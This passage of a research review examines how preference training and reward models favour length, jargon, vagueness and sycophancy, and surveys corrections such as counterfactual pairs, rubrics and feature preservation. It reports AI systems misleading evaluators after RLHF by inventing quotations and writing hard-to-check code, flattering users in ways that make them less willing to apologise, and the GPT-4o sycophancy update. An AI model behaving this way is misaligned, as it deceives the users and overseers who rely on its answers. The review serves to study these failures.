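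The instructions listed level of detail among the criteria, which may explain part of the preference for length. GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so the versions differed in more than the planted flaw and weren't strict counterfactual pairs. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are rough. Model judges have changed a great deal since 2023, while crowdworkers still have little reason to check facts, so the crowdworkers' results are more likely to hold today than the model judges' results.

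### Where reward models depart from people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same counterfactual pairs. They tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They define vagueness as touching on many points without saying anything specific about any.

For each question, GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer, rewrote it to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less. The two rewrites formed the pair, as in RATE. In one example, about the benefits of exercise, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version has "hemodynamic homeostasis". The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is presumably a misprint, because the structure pairs would make little sense otherwise.

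The researchers tested each feature with 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena users. Testing sycophancy required questions that express the user's opinion, so the researchers generated some, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language technology research, where a good answer has to be specific.

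Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Workers recruited through Prolific judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise. This weakens that comparison, since they knew what the study was testing. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, an open collection of preference pairs. The three model judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

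Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often a model chose the version with more of the feature, and how often its choice differed from the human majority's. The reward models' choices differed from the majority's on 39.4 per cent of pairs, averaged over the five features.

People chose the longer version 33.7 per cent of the time, and the reward models chose it 60.1 per cent. These were different reward models from those in RATE, but length bias remained after double rewriting, which suggests that it isn't only a measurement error. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9 per cent of the time, and the reward models chose it 47.5 per cent. The reward models therefore showed little preference either way on jargon, which people disliked. The reward models chose the vague version about 61 per cent of the time. On both jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from people's on more than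 half the pairs.

The reward models matched people most closely on structure. They chose the more structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on about 15 per cent of pairs. But two evaluators who each picked the structured version at random 89.5 per cent of the time would disagree on only 19 per cent. The match therefore mostly reflects a shared preference for structure, and is weak evidence that the reward models can distinguish questions that suit a list from those that don't.

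People and reward models can favour a feature at similar rates but choose differently on individual pairs. In the case of sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the two disagreed on 40.6 per cent of pairs. The model judges chose the more agreeable version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. They also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

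The researchers then looked for these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with only 20.9 per cent when jargon was tested in isolation. Different people made the two sets of choices, which may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise, which evaluators prefer. A reward model trained on these pairs will have difficulty separating jargon from expertise.

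### Teaching a reward model to ignore a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them further on pairs with altered answers. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged and kept it as the preferred one. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and for structure and jargon they also included some ordinary conversations.

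The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. A negative number in the last column means the reward models agreed with people more often.

| Feature | Choosing the version with more of the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
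| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | 4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | 3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The training clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. The reward models also chose the longer version less often, but their agreement with people on length hardly improved. Structure and sycophancy may have got slightly worse, though with so few questions the changes could be due to chance. Average disagreement over the five features fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. When the researchers corrected length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose the longer version 45.2 per cent of the time, down from 60.1, and the version with jargon about 23 per cent of the time, down from 47.5. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9 per cent.

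The results are mixed because of how the researchers made the new pairs. The added feature always appears in the losing answer, so training can only lower that feature's score. That suits jargon, which people dislike, but not lists, which they like. The new pairs also aren't counterfactual pairs, because the losing answer was already the worse one before GPT-4o altered it. A developer could instead ask people to choose between the two answers in counterfactual pairs and train on their choices, including the cases where they prefer the list, but this would mean paying for more labels.

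GPT-4o followed the same kind of rewriting instructions for training and testing, so the correction may work less well on jargon and vagueness in ordinary answers. The researchers corrected the reward models' scores but didn't train a system on them.

### Scoring attributes separately

Another approach is to ask evaluators about each attribute separately, as Wu and Aji did when they repeated their comparisons with questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4's judgements improved considerably. Overall, it had rated the long answer with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct one, but when asked only about accuracy, it rated the short one 165 points higher. It also stopped rating answers with bad grammar below those with major factual errors.

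Asking separate questions did little to improve crowdworkers' judgments. Even when asked only about accuracy, they rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. GPT-4 had apparently noticed many errors but given them too little weight. A separate question can correct that weighting, but it can't help crowdworkers report errors they haven't noticed.

Wu and Aji used the separate scores only for evaluation, but a developer can also train on them. A reward model can learn to predict separate ratings like those NVIDIA collects, and the developer then chooses how much weight to give each prediction when combining them. Suppose one answer about crows scores 4 for accuracy and 2 for helpfulness, while another scores 2 and 5. With equal weights the second answer wins by 7 to 6, but if accuracy counts double the first wins by 10 to 9. Evaluators who make a single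 overall choice set these weights without stating them, and each may use different ones. With separate scores, the developer has to set the weights openly and justify them.

### Keeping the mix of features stable

Training can turn a slight preference for detailed answers into a habit. Online training compounds this because the next set of pairs then contains few concise answers, and the system can no longer serve people who want them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, try to keep the original variety.

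The researchers start with 10,000 labelled preference pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o guesses which features decided the choice, picking one of five options in each of five categories: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The options for style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. They then train small classifiers to predict these features from the prompt alone, so they can assign features to new prompts that have no answers yet.

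The classifiers tend to miss the rarer features, so a further step adjusts their predictions until the mix of features matches the original data. Suppose conciseness decided 20 per cent of the original choices, but the classifier assigns it to only 5 per cent of new prompts. The adjustment raises the probability of conciseness, mainly on the prompts where it already seemed most plausible, until its share of the new prompts reaches 20 per cent.

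GPT-4o turns the assigned features into two differently worded instructions, and the system answers the prompt once under each. The system ranks the two answers by its own DPO score, then trains on the pair. The researchers repeated this for four rounds of 5,000 prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model, making the two instructions more alike each round so that the choices became harder. The table compares the result with two other online methods. GPT-4 judged both tests.

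| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, length-adjusted (%) | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.58 | 901 | 6.34 |
| Iterative DPO | 13.13 | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| SPA (labels from the system's own scores) | 14.23 | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| Preference Feature Preservation | 15.24 | 1,187 | 6.88 |

The most striking difference is in length. Kim and colleagues also tried two direct length penalties on iterative DPO, but the answers stayed above 1,600 characters. On a separate set of human choices, agreement between their system's internal preferences and people's rose during training from 47 to 73 per cent for harmlessness and from 63 to 81 per cent for honesty. Both figures fell with the other two methods. This test measures which of two given answers the system favours, rather than what it writes.

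It is less clear how much of the gain comes from preserving the mix. The AlpacaEval win rate was 12.52 per cent without the adjustment step and 12.30 per cent without the gradual increase in difficulty, both below plain iterative DPO. Assigning features at random still gave a score of 6.76 on MT-Bench, so almost any written instructions may account for much of the improvement on that benchmark.

The method also takes the original mix as correct. If the first evaluators chose too many answers for their confident tone, it will preserve that share. It relies on GPT-4o's guesses about why people chose an answer, and nobody checked those guesses by changing the feature. It covers only the 25 features on the list, so other biases can remain, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

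### Rubrics from chosen and rejected answers

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. It can be specific to one prompt, unlike a fixed list of features. Experts write good rubrics, but the work is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to derive rubrics from existing preference pairs.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, and asks for a rubric, a list of criteria that explain the difference. The criteria are either hard rules, which the prompt states explicitly, or principles, which describe good answers more generally. The same model then judges the pair using only the new rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model picks the rejected answer. They use the remaining rubrics to train two 8-billion-parameter models. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the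 other uses that rubric to compare two answers.

In one test, a user asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judging models chose the longer answer, which broke the limit. The rubric-based judge, whose rubric listed the limit as a hard rule, chose the answer that kept to it. Across ten test sets, the rubric-based judge averaged 70.1 per cent, compared with 61.7 for the best similar-sized competitor. The same base model scored 57.7 when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training.

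Liu, Xu and colleagues also used the judge to label pairs for DPO. The next table compares the resulting system with systems trained on labels from two ordinary reward models. IFEval tests whether a system follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, while InfoBench has more open-ended instructions. The last column averages Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InfoBench | General helpfulness |
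|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 43.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 |
| Rubric-based judge | 79.5 | 83.0 | 48.6 |

The rubric-based judge had its clearest advantage on IFEval, where the ordinary reward models made the system slightly worse. On the other tests, it was about level with the better of the two reward models. This makes sense because a rubric helps most when the prompt contains explicit demands that a judge might otherwise overlook.

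A successor, *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), found these rubrics needlessly long. Most had at least seven criteria, and deleting one or two at random before training changed the judge's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In CDRRM, a model first assesses each answer separately on the aspects that matter for the prompt, and must quote the words that support each finding. A second step turns the differences between the two assessments into a short rubric. Using rubrics from a rubric writer trained on 3,000 examples, an 8-billion-parameter judge with no additional training averaged 85.8 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 76.4 without a rubric and 79.0 with rubrics written in one step.

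The judge did especially well on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which uses length and formatting to mislead judges. It scored 81.1 per cent, while no single-score reward model in the comparison scored above 54.3. But this rubric writer, unlike the one in OpenRubrics, sees both answers before it writes. In one example, a user wanted an executive summary and one answer broke off mid-sentence. The rubric's first rule was that the summary must not be cut off. So some of the judging probably happens while the model writes the rubric. As of March 2026, Liu, Yan and colleagues had left training a system on these rubrics to future work.

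They describe the differences as "causal", but their method doesn't test this. A model reads two answers and suggests why one won, but nobody changes one feature at a time to see whether the choice changes. The filter in both projects checks only that a rubric leads to the recorded choice, so if evaluators picked an answer because it was long, a criterion asking for thorough detail will pass. Liu, Xu and colleagues accept that their rubrics may carry over biases from the preference data, especially on subjective questions.

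### Deciding which features count as quality

Even a perfect counterfactual test shows only that a feature causes people to choose an answer, not that the feature makes the answer better. If people choose confident false claims more often than cautious true ones, the test will correctly identify confidence as the cause, but whoever trains the system must still decide whether to reward it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues make this decision by taking people's choices as the target, so a reward model should pick the version with more of a feature about as often as people do. By that standard, their correction for sycophancy failed, because the reward models chose agreeable answers slightly less often than people before the correction and even less often afterward. A developer who regards flattery as harmful to users would call the same measured change an improvement.

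A feature's value also depends on the prompt. A numbered list helps someone install a program but would be out of place in a letter of condolence. A single correction for structure will be wrong in one of these cases, even if a researcher has measured the average effect accurately. Rubrics can handle this better because each prompt gets its own criteria, but somebody has to choose those criteria.

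Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, build rubrics without any preference labels. A model drafts five rubrics for a prompt, and the researchers test every criterion on sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A criterion's edge is how much more often the stronger model's answers meet it, so rates of 80 and 30 per cent give an edge of 0.5. The draft with the highest average edge becomes the starting point.

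A model then tries to write bad answers that would still score well on the rubric. A separate reviewer, who sees only the prompt and the answer, lists the answer's defects, which become new criteria. Finally, the researchers remove criteria that the weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than the stronger model's, and those that an evasive answer could meet. The remaining criteria count for 5, 3 or 1 points depending on their importance. If a rubric has one criterion of each weight, an answer that misses only the 3-point one scores 6 out of 9.

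The method is judged by how closely its rubrics agree with those that experts wrote for the same prompts, in fields such as medicine. When used to rank answers, its rubrics agreed with the experts' rubrics 9 per cent more than the best alternative method's did. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on them also scored 4.5 per cent higher on HealthBench, a medical test, than one trained on the closest competitor's rubrics.

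Here the experts decide what counts as quality when they write the rubrics used for comparison. Rubric construction instead relies on the assumption that a stronger model gives better answers, which brings back a form of the source confound. If the stronger model uses more headings, a criterion that rewards headings will have a high edge and may stay in the rubric unless an expert reviewing it removes that criterion.

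## When training makes answers more appealing but not better

A reward model can predict evaluators' choices perfectly and still lead a system to give worse answers, because evaluators sometimes prefer the worse answer. Training then makes the system give more of the kinds of answer that evaluators mistakenly prefer.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a factual question are correct, 45 per cent are obviously wrong, and 5 per cent are wrong but persuasive, perhaps because they include an invented statistic. Evaluators prefer the correct answer to the obviously wrong one 88 per cent of the time, but prefer the persuasive wrong answer to the correct one 57 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry scores of 0 for the correct answer, −2 for the obviously wrong one and 0.3 for the persuasive one match these percentages. The table shows what ideal training with a KL penalty would do with these scores,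 using the same formula as for H, M and V.

| | Correct | Obviously wrong | Persuasive but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| β = 0.5 | 83% | 1% | 15% |
| β = 0.1 | 33% | 0% | 67% |

Light training makes the system much more accurate, because evaluators can recognise most of its mistakes. But the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Persuasive answers made up a tenth of the wrong answers before training and more than nine-tenths afterwards. Heavy training leaves the system less accurate than at the start, although evaluators like its answers more than ever.

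This rise and fall resembles over-optimisation but has a different cause. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the small reward models gave high scores to answers that the gold model, which stood in for the evaluator, would have scored low. A developer can find such errors by showing the new answers to evaluators, and reduce them by collecting more preference pairs. If the evaluators themselves are mistaken, they will approve the new answers too, and more pairs will only train the reward model to reproduce their mistake more exactly.

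### Evaluators with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary preference training, when nobody intends the system to mislead. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could compare the answers evaluators approved with the correct ones.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between the correct answer to a question about it and the most tempting wrong answer, and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test whose correct answers were settled by three to five people working without a time limit. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a programming puzzle from the APPS dataset. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests (34 on average).

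The researchers used PPO to train the two models, which had about 7 billion parameters each and had first learned by imitation. For the reading task they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For programming they didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they studied how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the puzzle's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts.

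After training, 35 freelancers with experience of reading and question-answering judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and didn't tell evaluators which answers came from the trained model. In the table, an error is any wrong verdict, and a false positive is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepted. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

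| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the answers hardly any more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judged them worse than chance after training. They put in as much effort as before, since those judging the reading answers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540).

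The evaluators' comments help explain what training changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version argued consistently for its choice. On a question about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of statistics about economic benefits, which persuaded an evaluator to accept the wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests.

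When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the answers became more correct, and the wrong ones misled evaluators far less often. Reinforcement learning itself therefore did not cause the problem.

The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the training rewarded models for passing two easy tests and not for passing the hard ones. The reading results are stronger evidence, especially those from the general reward model, since developers widely use votes like those it was trained on. But most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators could not properly check the answers. The experiment therefore applies best to work that is slow to verify, such as a long report or a complicated program. It also used small models that are now old.

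Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. An earlier method had almost perfectly identified flawed code (AUC 0.993) from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. An improved version of that method did little better than guessing on programs from the model trained in the ordinary way.

### When agreement scores higher than correction

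Sycophancy can arise in the same way. A user who believes something false may prefer an answer that confirms it, and so may an evaluator who shares the belief or thinks agreement is kinder. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia build on this finding to work out when training on such preferences makes a system more sycophantic.

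Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree. Under ideal training with a KL penalty, that share changes by:

Change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. Since the other terms are never negative, sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

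Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.4 higher than every correction, and β is 0.5. If the reference model agrees 20 per cent of the time, the trained system will agree 36 per cent of the time. If the reference model agrees only 1 per cent of the time, the trained system will agree 2 per cent of the time. A model that almost always gives the correction before training is therefore fairly well protected, but only against light training. With β at 0.1, its rate of agreement would rise from 1 per cent to 36 per cent.

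A few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.5 lower than the corrections, while the other tenth, which are especially charming, score 1 higher. Corrections still score higher on average. If the reference model agrees 20 per cent of the time and β is 1, training reduces this to 17 per cent. But if β is 0.2, training raises it to 79 per cent, because the system has learned to give the charming answers. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version, with β at 1, would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

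Something similar can happen when the reward model learns from evaluators' choices. Suppose an agreeing answer beats a correction 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but is so bad in the tenth that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Evaluators choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall. Yet the average gap in Bradley–Terry scores is about 0.1 in favour of correction, because the large gap in the tenth pair outweighs the small gaps in the other nine. The win rate alone is therefore not enough to predict whether light training will push the system towards agreement or correction.

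Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's false belief, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. With best-of-n sampling, the share of sycophantic answers grew on those prompts as n increased, and fell on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a system more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others. This fits the finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that people chose the more flattering of two versions only about half the time.

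Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt is β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the first example above it is 0.4, which equals the advantage that agreement had. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a system with this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a cruder one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. To apply the correction, a developer has to detect agreement reliably, though answers often express it through tone or a choice of facts. The developer also has to know that the user's belief is false, because otherwise the penalty would discourage the system from agreeing with users who are right.

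### What earlier stages of training contribute

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. These included base models that had only learned to predict text and later versions that had been through imitation and preference training. The main experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which were smaller and older than the leading systems of 2026.

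In one test, the researchers put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question that the model would otherwise get right. They measured the right answer's lead without the claim, and how much of that lead the claim removed. The answer changes only if the claim removes the whole lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 2 in log-odds and the claim removes 3, so the model switches to the wrong answer. After further training, the lead is 8 and the claim removes 5, so the model keeps its answer even though the claim affected it more. A test that counts only changed answers would make the model seem less sycophantic after training.

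Every base model already gave more weight to some speakers than others, such as a professor over a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training often widened these differences but hardly changed their order. Across the five families and four sets of questions, the base and released models gave more weight to the same claim in 196 of 200 comparisons.

The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. If the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Most of the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and 6 to 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. If the user instead named a wrong alternative, the trained versions switched to it 61 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same claim came before the question.

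Models already had this habit of giving way after imitation training, so they can acquire it without any preference pairs. The demonstrations may still carry the effects of earlier preference training if some of them come from other chatbots. In the Tülu-3 family, the habit was strongest after imitation training, and preference training with DPO then reduced it. In OLMo-2, it grew with each stage, including DPO. Yao and colleagues read only the letter of each answer, so their results may not apply to models that reason before replying or that discuss open questions.

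### Advice about personal conflicts

Sycophancy is easier to identify in answers to factual questions, where it produces errors, than when someone asks whether they behaved badly towards a friend. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied whether models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and used a model judge to classify the answers.

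On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The third set contained statements about deception, illegal acts and other harmful behaviour, and the models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49 per cent more often than people do, therefore seems to be a difference in percentage points.

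The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0 per cent because of how the researchers chose the posts, so a model that judged conflicts carefully but sometimes disagreed with the forum would also look sycophantic. Disagreeing on half the posts is still a lot. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The researchers had set up the model either to side with the user or to disapprove.

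Participants in the live chats who spoke to the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, in which 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

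Yet participants rated the agreeable answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They trusted the agreeable model more and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as objective, fair or honest. Separate groups rated each kind of answer, so nobody chose between the two. But an app that collects ratings after a conversation gets much the same information, and a developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

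The study has no neutral condition, so it can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured what people intended just after a conversation, rather than what they later did.

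Researchers also disagree about who the models should be compared with. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng accepts that optimising for users' satisfaction may bias models towards agreement, but raises questions about the study's methods and interpretation. Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the model's role. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict because people often treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. They accept that close friends might answer differently, and leave open whether the gap between people and models would then be larger or smaller.

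### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update with this problem to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the unusually detailed account OpenAI later published, describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

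For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.4 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If its share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training now favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

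Before the launch, the new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

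The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

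OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates.

The account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. Whatever the exact cause, the trial with users failed because it tested whether the model pleased users, which OpenAI had partly trained it to do.

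### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

Developers also have a commercial reason to optimise for people's choices, because a high place on a public leaderboard is good publicity. In the same month as the GPT-4o update, Meta entered a different version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and changed its rules.

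The Decoder (2025) reported that the answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, when LMArena tested the version Meta had actually released, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. The gap shows how much tuning for voters can change a ranking, but not that the customised version was less accurate, since the votes don't measure accuracy separately.

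Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised the leaderboard more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model and disclose only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, so a company can't just report the highest score from its private tests. LMArena also disputed several figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 8.8 per cent, but LMArena put it at 40.9 per cent, because the lower figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena also rejected the claim that private testing could raise a score by more than 100 points, saying that the numbers behind it were unrelated to its leaderboard.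 Willison thought that LMArena's first reply missed the main objection, that companies could still try dozens of versions and release whichever scored best.

How much this matters depends on why one version scores best. If voters like all 27 versions equally and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high through luck alone. That advantage will disappear when the released model is rated on new votes. If voters like some versions more than others, the winner will keep its lead on new votes. The company has then carried out best-of-n sampling on whole models, with LMArena's visitors as the reward model. This method favors the version voters prefer, even if they prefer it for its length, emoticons or flattery.

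### Where evaluators' choices work, and what helps

This doesn't mean that preference training usually makes answers worse. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3. Best-of-n sampling reduced sycophancy on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, and DPO made Tülu-3 less likely to abandon a correct answer. As in the example of the three kinds of answer, training helps as long as evaluators can recognise the mistakes it has to remove.

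Developers can try to help evaluators recognise more mistakes, for example by giving them references, as WebGPT did, so that they can check a claim without researching it themselves. But the reading model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues invented some of its evidence and picked misleading fragments from a passage that evaluators had in front of them. A program that copies quotations directly from the source, like WebGPT's browser, can prevent invented quotations. Evaluators still have to read enough of the source to notice what the answer left out.

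Giving evaluators more time should help too. In QuALITY, several people working without a time limit were reliable enough to determine the correct answers. The task-specific reward model had also learned from people who judged without a time limit, but the system trained on it still became better at misleading evaluators who had three minutes. Careful labels for the original pairs may not be enough if training produces arguments unlike those in the pairs, or if people check the finished system in a hurry. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their results don't show how much more time the evaluators would have needed.

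The evidence for using experts is better, at least when they know how to spot the mistakes. In Wu and Aji's experiment, experts marked answers down heavily for major factual errors that crowdworkers let pass. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o that the user trial didn't reveal. But expertise doesn't guarantee that people will catch mistakes. The programming students were experienced with Python and still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

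Shapira and colleagues suspect that it would also help if users didn't judge the answers to their own prompts, but they didn't test this.

Asking people to judge answers later would address a different weakness: someone who has just read a flattering answer about a quarrel doesn't yet know what will happen if they refuse to apologise. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers train for long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update suggests the same. Neither group compared immediate ratings with later ones. Later ratings would also be harder to use, because fewer people would reply and the outcome of a quarrel depends on much besides the advice.

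In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, neither labelling an answer as AI-written nor giving it a neutral, machine-like tone measurably reduced the effect of an agreeable answer on participants' judgement of the conflict. Participants did trust an answer less when told it came from an AI rather than a person.

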